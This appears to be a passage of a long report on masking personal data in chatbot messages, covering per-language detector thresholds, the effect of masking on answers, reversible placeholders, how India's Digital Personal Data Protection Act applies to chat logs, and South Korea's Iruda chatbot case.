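If leaking one name is as bad as masking nine words by mistake, the operator should mask every group of words in which at least 10% are names. That means a threshold of 0.10 in English and 0.02 in Hindi. With a threshold of 0.10 for both, the detector would miss Hindi words that are as likely to be names as many of the English words it masks.

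Older language models had even larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that the gap in Meta's Llama 3 averaged 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on data from widely used languages made models more confident in languages with little data, but hardly more accurate. An operator who trains Privacy Filter on English chats should therefore recheck the Hindi threshold afterwards.

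Setting a separate threshold for each language does not make protection equal. The scores in Du and colleagues' study also separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English. To get back to 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models could accept only 60% of their answers, compared with 85% in English. A detector with the same weakness would have to mask much more harmless text in Tamil to reach its English recall.

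### Setting thresholds from local messages

The operator needs a sample of real messages from each locale, with every personal span labelled by people who know the language. Hindi in Latin letters should count as a separate locale from Hindi in Devanagari, because a detector can behave differently on each. The operator then runs the detector with a threshold close to zero, so that it returns even unlikely spans with their scores. For each type of data, a short program tries every possible threshold and adds up

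C_leak × leaked spans + C_over × wrongly masked spans

The operator should use the threshold with the lowest total, then confirm it on labelled messages that were not used to choose it, because the best result on a small sample is partly due to luck.

Privacy Filter's six settings can't give names and dates different thresholds. To do that, the operator has to bypass the decoder and use the label probabilities directly, for example by adding up the probabilities of the four name labels for each token. Without the decoder, it is harder to find where a span begins and ends.

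The sample size depends on how precisely the operator wants to know recall. For an expected recall r and a margin of error m, the number of personal spans needed is about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

If the expected recall is 0.90, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes 139 spans, and to within 3 points takes 385. To be 95% confident that a detector finds at least 99% of Aadhaar numbers, an operator needs to test it on 299 of them with no misses. Spans from the same conversation provide less information because their errors tend to cluster.

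These numbers refer to spans of one type in one locale. If one message in 50 contains a home address, finding 139 addresses means reading about 7,000 messages. The operator can reduce the reading by labelling a larger share of the messages that a very sensitive detector flags. It must still label a random share of the rest and give those messages more weight in the calculation, or it will overlook addresses the detector missed.

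Du and colleagues' results suggest that a modest labelled sample gives most of the benefit of resetting the threshold for each language. With 50 labelled items, the accuracy of accepted answers rose from 92.5% to 93.7%. It reached 94.7% with 200 items and 94.9% with 500. For a detector that covers eight types in ten locales, labelling 200 spans for each type in each locale would mean 16,000 spans, which few operators will label. It makes sense to start with the types whose leaks do the most harm and use one threshold for the others.

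A simpler method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. With 500 items per language, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.1% to 2.9%. Applying the number chosen for English to the other languages made the models underconfident instead.

The local sample should not be translated from English. In all 23 comparisons by Du and colleagues, models did better on questions translated by a language model than on the same questions translated by people. On one reading test, the gap between Tamil and English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 points with machine translations. An operator who translates English test messages into Tamil would therefore probably set the threshold too high.

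With 500 to 1,000 labelled texts, training a detector becomes an alternative to adjusting an existing one. XLM-RoBERTa overtook Privacy Filter after 100 examples in French, German and Spanish. In Uppala's tests, under the same lenient scoring, it needed about 500 examples to do so on synthetic English text and about 1,000 on medical text.

### What masking does to the chatbot's answers

The harm done by a wrong mask depends on the task. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models original and masked versions of the questions from eleven standard tests. The masked versions used numbered placeholders, so that within a text London was always "LOC-1" and Berlin "LOC-2". A program put the original words back into the answers before they were scored. The table gives some of the scores for GPT-4o mini,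 a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Task | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from supplied documents | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Academic and professional questions | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Medical questions | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Following instructions | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| English to German translation | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning about a long story | 0.70 | 0.70 |

All five models did much worse at answering from documents, a task many customer-support chatbots perform. The number of masked items does not explain the drop. The documents averaged 79 masked items and the long stories 67, yet GPT-4o mini did no worse on the stories and the other models did only slightly worse.

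The results probably overstate how much masking only personal data would harm the model's answers, because the tool over-masked, removing much that was not personal. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun", and the model chose a wrong answer. In another question, it removed two exchange rates, and the model could no longer determine whether the euro had risen.

Masking can also improve answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that draws on old support tickets. Its answers improved after the developers masked identifiers in 81% of the tickets. Before that, it had sometimes copied details from an earlier case into a new answer. With placeholders, it wrote templates the user could fill in. The masking still missed full names in running text, and a test question made the assistant repeat a technician's name. Several local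 organisations were named after rivers and villages that share their names with people, so the developers masked only names confirmed by a dictionary.

### Reversible placeholders

If Sunita writes about a dispute between her brother and her landlord, using the same placeholder for both makes the message hard to understand. Numbered placeholders distinguish the two men. In a separate comparison on the long stories, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with plain category names and 0.52 with the same marker for every item. Adding a note that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

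Numbered placeholders also let a program on the user's device put the real values back into the answer, as with Monadic Chat's local detector. This fails if the model changes, invents or omits a placeholder. The program in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores only placeholders that match an entry in its table of real values and pass further checks, so an invented placeholder stays visible instead of being replaced with somebody's name.

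Models usually copy placeholders correctly. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) tested this on Russian documents with two open models. The program could restore between 98.3% and 100% of the placeholders in the answers, and all of them with a more tolerant search. These rates don't count names that the model left out. With one small model, only 15 of 40 answers contained any placeholders when the program used its own format, and 26 of 40 when it used a generic one.

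Russian names change their endings with their role in the sentence, which causes a further problem. The same study warns that some of its Russian results are too high because the program had stored names in the wrong form. Marathi names change in a similar way. If the table contains "Sunitala" ("to Sunita"), the program will insert that form even where the answer needs "Sunita".

Some systems replace personal data with realistic stand-ins instead of placeholders, so that "Sunita Yadav" becomes another person's name. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared the two methods on 1,123 synthetic English queries. Queries with stand-ins were 94.85% similar to the originals, compared with 81.59% for queries with placeholders. These scores measure how much the query changed, not how good the answer was. A language model that tried to guess the hidden values recovered 3 of 196 from the placeholders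 and none from the stand-ins.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a program that encrypts phone and card numbers into others of the same format and chooses replacement names from lists. The program detected 97.9% of the personal data, protected 95.2% of what it detected and restored 99.9% of values exactly. If the first two figures can be multiplied, about 7% of the personal data went to the model unprotected.

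The replacement names come from fifteen locales that use Latin letters, so the method would need new lists for names in Devanagari. It would also need to match each replacement to the person's gender, because Hindi verbs change with gender. If "Rahul" replaced Sunita, the model might write her letter with masculine verbs, and restoring her name would not correct them. An invented Aadhaar number could also belong to a real person, as nearly 2% of randomly chosen valid numbers do. A program can avoid this by starting its invented numbers with 0 or 1.

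Where restoration works well, it lowers the best threshold, because a wrong mask does less harm if the user gets the original word back. Suppose reversible placeholders halve the harm of a wrong mask. An operator who used to consider a leak nine times as harmful as a wrong mask would now consider it eighteen times as harmful, and the threshold would fall from 0.10 to about 0.05.

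## India's data protection Act applied to chatbot logs

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, will soon govern everything an operator does with a chat, including masking it. The Act does not mention AI, so operators must infer the rules for chat logs from its general provisions. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) defines the data fiduciary as the party that decides the purpose and means of processing, and the data principal as the person the data is about.

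Suppose that on 1 June 2027 Sunita sends an Indian online shop's chatbot the message about her missing refund, which includes her name, age, address and Aadhaar number. The chatbot runs on an American company's model, and a cloud provider stores the log.

### The timetable and the older rules

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) supplied the Act's details in its *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. The Act and the Rules take effect in three stages.

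| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Duties of data fiduciaries, rights of data principals, and the Board's inquiries and penalties |

PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government summary, dates the Rules to 14 November, one day after the Gazette notification. The law firm Trilegal also gives 13 May 2027 as the date of the last stage.

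A consent manager is a registered company through which people can give, review and withdraw their consent to many businesses in one place. If several chatbot operators joined one, Sunita could use it to stop all of them from training on her chats. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported on 14 November that the ministry had opened a portal where companies could apply to register with the Data Protection Board, the new regulator.

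The Board had no members to decide on these applications. The ministry had invited applications for the posts of chairperson and four members in May, but an official confirmed that the appointments were still not final as of 14 November (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Courts were already referring litigants to the Board in August (Chaudhary, *India's Data Protection Board*, 2026), and Verma (*DPDP Dilemma*, 2026) questioned whether the Board was ready for the consent managers. If the posts are still empty in May 2027, operators will have duties but nobody will be there to investigate breaches. South Korea's regulator has already fined a chatbot company.

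Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline and notify cross-border restrictions* describes a proposal to bring forward the deadline for "significant data fiduciaries" to November 2026. The government designates these organisations for reasons such as the volume and sensitivity of their data, and they could include operators of AI systems. The official statement that IANS reported still gave May 2027 for the duties of data fiduciaries, so the proposal has apparently not taken effect.

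Until then, section 43A of the Information Technology Act and a set of rules from 2011 remain in force. Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn* confirms that the last stage repeals them. Under section 43A, a company that negligently fails to secure sensitive personal data must compensate anyone who suffers a loss as a result. The 2011 rules count passwords, bank and card details, health, sexual orientation and biometrics as sensitive. Names, addresses and Aadhaar numbers are not on the list, so section 43A would not help Sunita if the shop leaked her refund message today.

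The new Act covers all of those details but provides no compensation. The government keeps the penalties, and civil courts may not hear matters within the Board's powers. From May 2027, a person whose card number leaks from a chat log can complain to the Board but can no longer claim compensation under section 43A.

### Who is responsible for the log

The shop is the data fiduciary for Sunita's chat because it chose to offer the chatbot and decides what happens to the messages. The American company and the cloud provider are data processors as long as they handle her message only on the shop's behalf. The shop needs a valid contract with each, but no contract can transfer its responsibility under the Act. If the American company loses the log, the Board would pursue the shop, which could then try to recover its losses from the company.

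If the American company also uses the message to improve its own models, it becomes a data fiduciary because it is pursuing its own purpose, and it needs its own legal ground. If Sunita uses the company's chatbot app directly, the company is the data fiduciary from the start. If the shop instead runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer never receives her message and has no duties towards her.

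Operators abroad fall under the Act if their processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. This clearly includes an American company that sells chatbot subscriptions there. A foreign website that is merely accessible from India is a harder case, because the Act does not define "offering". Prices in rupees or a Hindi interface would probably count as evidence of an offer.

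An Indian company that labels chats for a foreign AI developer is exempt from the Act's rules on notice, consent and erasure if the people in the chats are outside India, but it must still protect the data.

### Notice and consent

An operator may process personal data only with consent or for one of the "certain legitimate uses" that the Act lists. One of these covers data that a person provides voluntarily for a specified purpose, unless she indicates that she does not consent. In the Act's own example, which resembles a chat, a person messages an estate agent, shares personal data and asks for help finding a flat to rent. The agent may use the data until the person no longer wants help. By the same reasoning, the shop may use Sunita's name to trace her refund without asking for formal consent.

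The Act requires a notice only when an operator asks for consent, but it defines "specified purpose" as the purpose mentioned in a notice. Read strictly, this means an operator can't rely on voluntary disclosure without giving a notice first. An operator can avoid this problem by showing a notice before the chat begins.

Under MeitY's Rules, a notice must make sense on its own, itemise the personal data, state each purpose and link to a way of withdrawing consent. People must be able to read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution, which include Hindi and Maithili but not Bhojpuri. Itemising the data is difficult for a chatbot because users can type anything, and a description such as "whatever you write" would be accurate but hardly itemised. The shop could run a detector on a sample of its chats and list the types of data people often give.

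Consent covers only the data that is necessary for the purpose. In another of the Act's examples, a user agrees to give a telemedicine app access to her contact list, but her consent doesn't cover the list because the app doesn't need it. The shop doesn't need an Aadhaar number to pay a refund of 250 rupees, so Sunita's consent probably doesn't cover the number, even though she typed it herself. This gives the shop a good reason to mask the number when it arrives.

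### Using the log for training

Sunita gave her details to get her money back, so the operator can't rely on voluntary disclosure as its ground for training a model on them. It would ordinarily need her consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unconditional, and given through a clear affirmative action. A line in the terms of service would probably not be enough. If a dispute reaches the Board, the operator must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent.

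A chatbot user can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. Training done before she withdraws it remains lawful, but the operator has to leave her chats out of later training. The Act doesn't settle whether a model that has memorised her address still contains her personal data, or whether the operator would have to remove the address.

Some operators may argue that they don't need consent because training a model is research. The Act exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the operator follows the standards in the Rules. It doesn't define research or limit the exemption to universities, which supports the argument for companies that train commercial models. But if the exemption is read this broadly, nearly any product development could count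 as research, and little would remain of the consent requirement.

The word "necessary" also makes the exemption harder to rely on. An operator that could train an equally good model on masked chats would struggle to show that it needed the names. The exemption is a much better fit for a study that counts how many chats contain Aadhaar numbers than for routine training of a commercial model.

Official guidance on AI has not resolved this. MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. They leave for further work both the use of publicly available personal data for training and the conflict between AI and limits on the purposes for which data can be used.

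Operators may keep using logs from before May 2027 if the users consented at the time, but they must send those users a notice as soon as reasonably practicable. The Act also lets the government exempt startups from the duties to give notice and to erase data. For five years after commencement, the government may exempt any class of data fiduciary from any provision.

### Security, breaches and penalties

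A data fiduciary must take "reasonable security safeguards", and MeitY's Rules give as examples encryption, obfuscation, masking and "virtual tokens" that stand for the real data. Numbered placeholders with a separate table of real values seem to fit that last description. The Rules also require access controls, records of who has looked at the data, backups and security terms in contracts with processors. The shop could satisfy several of these duties by giving analysts a masked copy and letting only a few people open the original.

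Neither the Act nor the Rules set a minimum recall. RECAP missed 37% of the personal data in its Hindi test, and nobody yet knows whether the Board would consider such a detector reasonable. An operator that had measured recall on its own Hindi messages would have a better defence than one that relied on a vendor's English score.

Under the Act, a breach includes any accidental disclosure that compromises the confidentiality of personal data, with no minimum level of harm, so emailing one unmasked chat to the wrong person would count. The operator must then tell the affected people without delay what happened, what the likely consequences are and how they can protect themselves. It must also inform the Board without delay and send it a detailed report within 72 hours, unless the Board allows more time.

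A leak of masked chats makes these duties harder to carry out. The shop would have to find out which customers' details the detector had missed, and the same detector would miss most of them on a second run. The shop would need a more sensitive detector, human readers or a comparison with its customer records. If the masked copy contained no account numbers, the shop would also need the original log to know whom to contact.

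The Act sets these maximum penalties. One crore is ten million.

| Breach | Maximum, in crore rupees |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | 250 |
| Failing to report a personal data breach | 200 |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | 200 |
| Breaking the extra rules for significant data fiduciaries | 150 |
| Most other breaches by an operator | 50 |

A shop that secured its log badly and then concealed the leak could face penalties of up to 450 crore (4.5 billion) rupees. The maximum penalties don't rise with a company's revenue, so they threaten a small operator much more than a global one. The government may raise them by notification, up to twice their original level.

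The Board can impose a penalty only for a "significant" breach. It must consider, among other things, the type of data, how long the breach lasted and what the operator did to limit the harm. Masking could therefore help an operator even if the detector missed some names. Once an operator has been penalized at least twice, the Board can advise the government to block its service in India.

### Deletion requests and the one-year minimum

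Suppose the shop pays the refund on 10 June 2027, and Sunita asks it to erase her chat five days later. The Act gives her a right to erasure and separately requires the shop to delete personal data once the data has served its purpose. The Press Information Bureau says such requests must be answered within 90 days, but the Rules attach that limit to grievances and don't clearly apply it to requests.

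The shop must still keep the chat, because rule 8(3) requires a data fiduciary to retain personal data, the associated traffic data and other logs for at least one year from the date of processing. The fiduciary must then erase them unless another law or a government notification requires longer retention. In an example from the Rules, an e-book seller must keep a customer's details for a year even if she deletes her account.

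| Date | Event | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Sunita sends the message | Protect it and start the one-year period |
| 10 June 2027 | The shop pays the refund | Keep the chat, though it has served its purpose |
| 15 June 2027 | Sunita withdraws her consent and asks for erasure | Stop other uses, such as training, and keep the chat in storage |
| 1 June 2028 | The year ends | Erase the chat and make the processors erase their copies |

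The table makes the starting date look more certain than it is. The Act counts storage as processing, so, read literally, the one-year period would restart every day the data is stored and never end. The e-book example counts from the transaction instead, which is surely what the ministry meant.

A separate rule requires operators to keep logs and personal data for one year to detect security breaches. Rule 8(3) instead serves state purposes listed in a schedule, including national security, functions the state performs under other laws, and deciding which companies to designate as significant. Officials can demand information for these purposes, and in security cases they can forbid the operator to tell the user. A chat that Sunita believes she has deleted can remain available to the government for months.

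The ministry's power to make this rule is open to argument. The Act allows an operator to refuse erasure where a law requires retention, and the Rules are law, so the two seem compatible. But the Act permits only rules consistent with it, and a critic could argue that a duty to retain nearly all personal data turns a narrow exception into the normal case and leaves little of the right to erasure for the first year. The text supports the argument for compatibility more clearly. To accept the critic's argument, a court would have to weigh the Act's purpose, or the constitutional right to privacy, against its wording.

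The one-year minimum also conflicts with privacy features that many chatbot users value. A "temporary chat" that the operator deletes after 30 days would break the rule if it contained personal data. A contract under which the American company deletes each message immediately may not comply either, because in another of the Rules' examples, a company that stores customer records with a cloud provider must ensure that the provider also keeps them for a year. The shop could argue that its own copy serves every purpose of the rule, but the example doesn't mention that option.

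Masking before storage raises a similar problem. If the shop's gateway receives Sunita's Aadhaar number, replaces it with [ID NUMBER] and discards the original, the shop has arguably failed to retain personal data it processed. A cautious shop would keep the original in an encrypted archive for a year and use only the masked copy. This satisfies the retention rule but preserves the data a thief would want. A detector on Sunita's phone avoids the problem because the shop never receives the number.

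### Children and transfers abroad

The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. Before processing a child's personal data, an operator must obtain verifiable consent from a parent and check that the person claiming to be the parent is an identifiable adult. The operator may not track children, monitor their behaviour or direct targeted advertising at them. An operator whose general chatbot helps a 16-year-old with homework therefore needs a parent's consent to process any of the child's personal data. A school has a partial exemption for monitoring its pupils' educational activities and safety.

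MeitY's examples begin with a user who says she is a child, and they don't explain how far an operator must look for children who don't declare their age. A detector that finds ages could help. If someone types "meri umar 14 hai" ("I am 14"), the operator has evidence that it would be unwise to ignore, and masking the age without acting on it would hide the fact that the user may be a child. The Rules exempt checks that confirm a user is not a child from the ban on monitoring and the parental consent requirement, so a narrow search for ages seems permissible.

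In 2026, the government issued an order under its power to remove difficulties in applying the Act. The order clarifies the audit duty and consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), which does not list masking or training among the order's subjects. Such an order must be consistent with the Act, so it could not have created a new exemption for chat logs.

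Sending personal data abroad is easier under the Act than under many countries' laws. The shop may send Sunita's message to the United States without prior approval, unless the government restricts transfers to that country. The government can also set conditions on giving the data to a foreign state or its agencies. Significant data fiduciaries may have to keep certain kinds of data in India, along with traffic data about its flow, if a government committee recommends it. If the committee chose a kind that people often type into chats, such as health details, a large operator would have to detect it before sending messages to a model abroad. Any item it missed would be sent unmasked and would break the transfer restriction.

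### Sensitive details and Aadhaar numbers

Unlike the 2011 rules, the Act has no special class of sensitive data. The same duties apply to Sunita's surname and to a message about her diabetes, so an operator can't protect only a short list of serious details. Sensitivity still matters when the government designates significant data fiduciaries and when the Board sets a penalty. An operator may set different detection thresholds for health details and city names, but the Act applies to both, as well as to personal details that detectors have no label for.

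Aadhaar numbers have additional protection under the Aadhaar Act of 2016 and its regulations. Any company that collects an Aadhaar number must have a lawful purpose, tell the holder the purpose and whether giving the number is voluntary, and obtain consent. It may not use the number for anything else or share it without consent. Nobody may publish a person's Aadhaar number, and a company that publishes records containing Aadhaar numbers must redact them first.

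These rules are written for cases where a company asks for the number, but Sunita typed hers without being asked. The shop could argue that it never meant to collect the number. That argument is weak once the shop has stored the number, and weaker if it sends the number to the American company. The safest course is to block or mask the number before it leaves her phone and tell her that the shop doesn't need it.

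The Aadhaar regulations also forbid keeping a number for longer than its purpose requires, which conflicts with the one-year minimum. If the number serves no purpose in the refund, the regulations point to immediate deletion, while rule 8(3) points to keeping it until June 2028. The Act prevails over other laws in a conflict, but it is uncertain whether that priority extends to the one-year minimum, which is in the Rules. The security retention rule has an exception for when another law requires otherwise, but rule 8(3) has no such exception for earlier deletion.

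### When a user types someone else's details

Suppose Sunita asks a general chatbot to write to her landlord, Mohan Gupta, who has not returned her deposit. She types his name, phone number and address. He has never used the chatbot and doesn't know about her message to it.

The Act does not apply to personal data that an individual processes for a personal or domestic purpose. This exemption covers Sunita, but the operator is a company with its own reasons for keeping the log. An operator could argue that the exemption takes the whole chat outside the Act, but that reading would remove most private chats, including the users' own details, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's purpose.

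If the Act does apply to the operator, it needs a ground for processing Mohan's data. He has not consented, and the ground of voluntary disclosure covers only data that data principals provide themselves. The exemption for enforcing a legal claim might cover the letter about the deposit, since its wording isn't limited to any particular party's claim. It would not cover a birthday poem for a friend. On this reading, the operator breaks the law whenever its chatbot writes such a poem with the friend's name in it, though a regulator is unlikely to enforce the Act that strictly.

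On a third view, Sunita decides the purpose and the operator is her processor. Neither has to obtain Mohan's consent, because Sunita's purpose is domestic, which exempts her, and the Act places its duties on data fiduciaries, which the operator is not. This view works reasonably well for writing the letter but fails for later uses, because Sunita didn't ask the operator to analyse the chat or train a model on it. For those purposes the operator is a data fiduciary, and it has no obvious ground for using Mohan's details.

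The third view gives the most workable result. Under it, the model can use Mohan's name in the letter, but the operator should mask it before using the log for anything else. A detector cannot reliably tell whether a name belongs to the user or to someone else, so in practice the operator would have to mask all names. Getting Sunita's permission to train on the chat would not remove the need to mask Mohan's name, because she cannot consent for him.

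Mohan would also have difficulty protecting himself. Only people who have given the operator consent or provided their data voluntarily have rights of access and erasure, so he has neither right. He can complain to the operator and then to the Board, but only if he learns about the chat. The operator must inform him of a leak that affects him, but the Rules provide for doing so through his user account or contact details he has registered, and he has neither.

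The Act is simpler to apply when someone types another person's details at work. If a clinic's receptionist pastes a patient's file into a chatbot, the purpose is not domestic. The clinic is the data fiduciary and needs a legal ground. The chatbot's operator is the clinic's processor as long as it uses the file only for the clinic.

### When a user shares a chat publicly

The Act doesn't apply to personal data that the data principal herself has made publicly available. It gives the example of a blogger who posts her own personal data on social media. Whether this exemption applies matters for collections such as the shared chats that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied.

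A company that wants to train on such chats could argue that the user's case is the same as the blogger's, because she pressed a button that created a public link and anyone with the link could open the chat. The Act has no test for how many readers she expected, and a company collecting the pages could not find out.

A user could reply that sending a link to her sister is not publication. She may not have known that search engines could find the page, and if the operator's settings exposed it, the operator made it public. Much would depend on the button's wording, since "anyone can find this chat" supports the company's view and "share with a friend" supports the user's. The exemption seems strong for a chat someone posts on a public forum and weak for an obscure link that a search engine happened to index.

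Even on the company's reading, the exemption covers only the user's own data. If Sunita publicly posts her letter to her landlord, the exemption covers her name but not Mohan's, because he did not publish it himself. A company that collects the chat must still find a legal ground for processing his details or remove them. A detector designed to mask all names would remove his, unless it failed to recognize it.

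The Act also leaves unclear whether the exemption covers the operator's private copy. The exemption applies to data that someone has made public, without distinguishing between copies, so an operator might claim that the original log is exempt too. A user who shares one answer could then lose her right to have the conversation erased. A narrower reading that exempts only the public parts fits the blogger example better. The Act also has no provision for a user who later deletes the link.

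### Whether a masked log is still personal data

If a masked log is no longer personal data, the operator may keep it indefinitely, train on it and sell it without consent. The Act does not define anonymous data or provide a test for it. An operator can only apply the definition of personal data, which is data about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data".

One can argue from that definition that if nobody can identify Sunita from "[NAME] has not received a refund", the sentence is no longer about an identifiable person and the Act doesn't apply to it. This argument is convincing for a sentence that contains nothing else. It also gives operators a legal reason to mask thoroughly, which they would lack if masked logs always remained personal data.

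The opposing argument is that masking is only a security measure. MeitY's Rules list it among the ways to protect personal data, which suggests that masked data can remain personal data. The words "in relation to" also seem to allow for combining the log with other information. A masked chat that still contains an account number identifies Sunita to anyone who has the customer database, and numbered placeholders identify her to anyone who has the table of real values.

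The one-year minimum strengthens this second argument. While the shop keeps the original chat, it can match the masked version to it by comparing the remaining words. During that year, the shop can hardly claim to be unable to identify the people in its masked log. An outside researcher who receives only the masked copy can't make this comparison, and the Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

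Personal data that a detector misses is still a problem after the operator deletes the original log. Suppose a log has 100,000 conversations, 8,000 of which contain personal data, and the detector fully masks 90% of those. Personal data remains in 800 conversations, less than 1% of the log. The Act applies to these 800, but the operator doesn't know which they are, so it has to treat the whole log as if it contained personal data. A reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen conversations would find two or three of the 800 on average, and would find none about one time in eleven.

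The Act sets no minimum amount of personal data, so it still applies to logs in which a detector has missed only a little. The amount missed is more relevant to whether the safeguards were reasonable and whether a breach was significant. The detector's score may also understate that amount, because an unusual job, a village and an illness can together identify someone even if the detector finds every name and number.

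The Board could borrow a test from European law, under which data is personal if anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology required. European regulators are still working out how to apply it, and Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board has issued new draft guidance on anonymisation. Under such a test, a log could stop being personal data even if a determined expert might identify someone with great effort. A log containing Sunita's full name and address would still be personal data.

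Until the Board or a court decides otherwise, an Indian operator has good reason to treat a masked chat log as personal data by protecting it, stating its uses in the notice and setting a date for erasing it. Totals are much safer to keep. A table showing that 412 customers complained about refunds in June contains no names that a detector could have missed, and the operator can keep it after erasing the original and masked logs.

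## South Korea's Iruda case and China's rules on chatbot logs

In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined a start-up called Scatter Lab for using its customers' private messages to build a chatbot. China's rules deal more directly with what people type into chatbots, but few published decisions show how officials apply them. India's Data Protection Board has not yet decided a case about a chatbot.

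### How private messages became a chatbot's replies

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. People gave Science of Love their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and paid for an analysis of the affection in them. The conversations included the other person's messages, so the company also received messages from people who had never used its apps.

On 23 December 2020, Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports that it had more than 320,000 users by early January, 85% of them teenagers. *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the regulator's decision, gives a total of more than 750,000 users within a month of the launch.

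PIPC found that the company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users. It also found that the company had put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda picked its replies. The replies were therefore sentences that real women had sent to someone they knew, including any addresses they contained.

Within weeks, users complained that Iruda's replies contained personal data. Bu, in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*, reported that Iruda had mentioned real names and detailed addresses. Some users said that when they typed an ex-partner's pet name for them, Iruda answered in a similar tone. Choi also mentions bank account numbers. These accounts all come from users' complaints, and nobody seems to have published a count of the replies that contained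 personal data.

Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January 2021 (Chae, 2021, *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*), and PIPC opened its investigation the next day. At first the company offered to delete data only for users who asked. On 15 January it decided to discard Iruda's whole database and the trained model once the investigations were over, according to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. This meant nobody had to settle whether an operator must remove personal data that a model has memorised, a question still open in India.

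### What the company had filtered out

Scatter Lab told reporters that it had de-identified all its training data by deleting names, phone numbers, addresses, digits and English text. PIPC found that the company had taken no such step before training the model. Both statements could be partly true if the company filtered only the response database, but no such distinction appears in reports of the decision.

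A filter like the one the company described would still have missed a lot of personal data. Deleting every digit removes phone numbers and resident registration numbers without a checksum, but it also removes times and prices. It doesn't catch numbers spelled out in Korean, such as 공일공 for 010. If Iruda did output account numbers in digits, the company can't have applied the filter to every sentence.

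Names are harder to detect. Korean friends call each other by their given names, often with an ending attached, as in 민지야 ("Minji!"). A detector that relies on surnames would find 김민지 ("Kim Minji") but could easily miss 민지야. As in Hindi, a name can also be an ordinary word. "Iruda" can be read as a surname and given name, Lee Luda, or as the verb "to achieve".

The only firm evidence of what a filter missed comes from a different leak. Between October 2019 and January 2021, Scatter Lab had AI models and a sample of real KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company admitted its automatic filter had failed to remove some of the names. PIPC counted 1,431 sentences with 22 given names and 34 place names, plus the users' gender and whether they were writing to a friend or a partner. The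 company put the total at about 1,700 sentences.

Sources disagree on how specific the place names were. Future of Privacy Forum writes that they excluded districts and neighbourhoods, but Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, and the lawyer Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, write that they were given at that level. The Forum's English account is probably a mistranslation. The difference matters because a neighbourhood and a given name might be enough for a colleague or an ex-partner to identify who wrote a message, while "Seoul" hardly narrows it down.

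Twenty-two names in 1,431 sentences is one in every 65. This isn't enough to calculate the filter's recall, because nobody has reported how many names the sample contained before filtering. If the response database had contained names at the same rate, it would have held about 1.5 million of them. The GitHub sample was older than Iruda, so the company may have improved its filter in the meantime.

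Even a very good detector would have missed many names in a database of this size. If 1% of the 100 million sentences contained a name, a detector with a recall of 0.99, better than most of those described above achieve on Asian languages, would have left 10,000 names that Iruda could repeat to strangers. Scatter Lab could have reduced the risk much further by having people write the replies, or by keeping only short, common sentences that many different users had typed, such as "Did you eat?", which identifies nobody.

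### Which violations a better detector would have prevented

PIPC announced its decision on 28 April 2021. Its chairperson, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts the commission consulted had disagreed. The commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, listed below according to Jo's report.

| Violation | Would better detection have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love: no clear notice and consent | No |
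| Text At and Science of Love: data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent | No, the apps needed an age check |
| Text At and Science of Love: information about users' sex lives without separate consent | Only if the apps had removed it before storing anything |
| Text At and Science of Love: keeping the data of people who had left | No |
| Text At and Science of Love: not deleting or separating the data of people inactive for over a year | No |
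| Iruda: data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent | No |
| Iruda: use of messages beyond the purpose of collection | Not by itself |
| GitHub: sharing pseudonymised data that could identify people | Largely |

Only the GitHub violation was mainly a failure to detect personal data. Most of the other violations concern whose data the company collected, what it told those people and how long it kept the data. The company was accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 across the three services, because it did not ask for users' ages on any of them.

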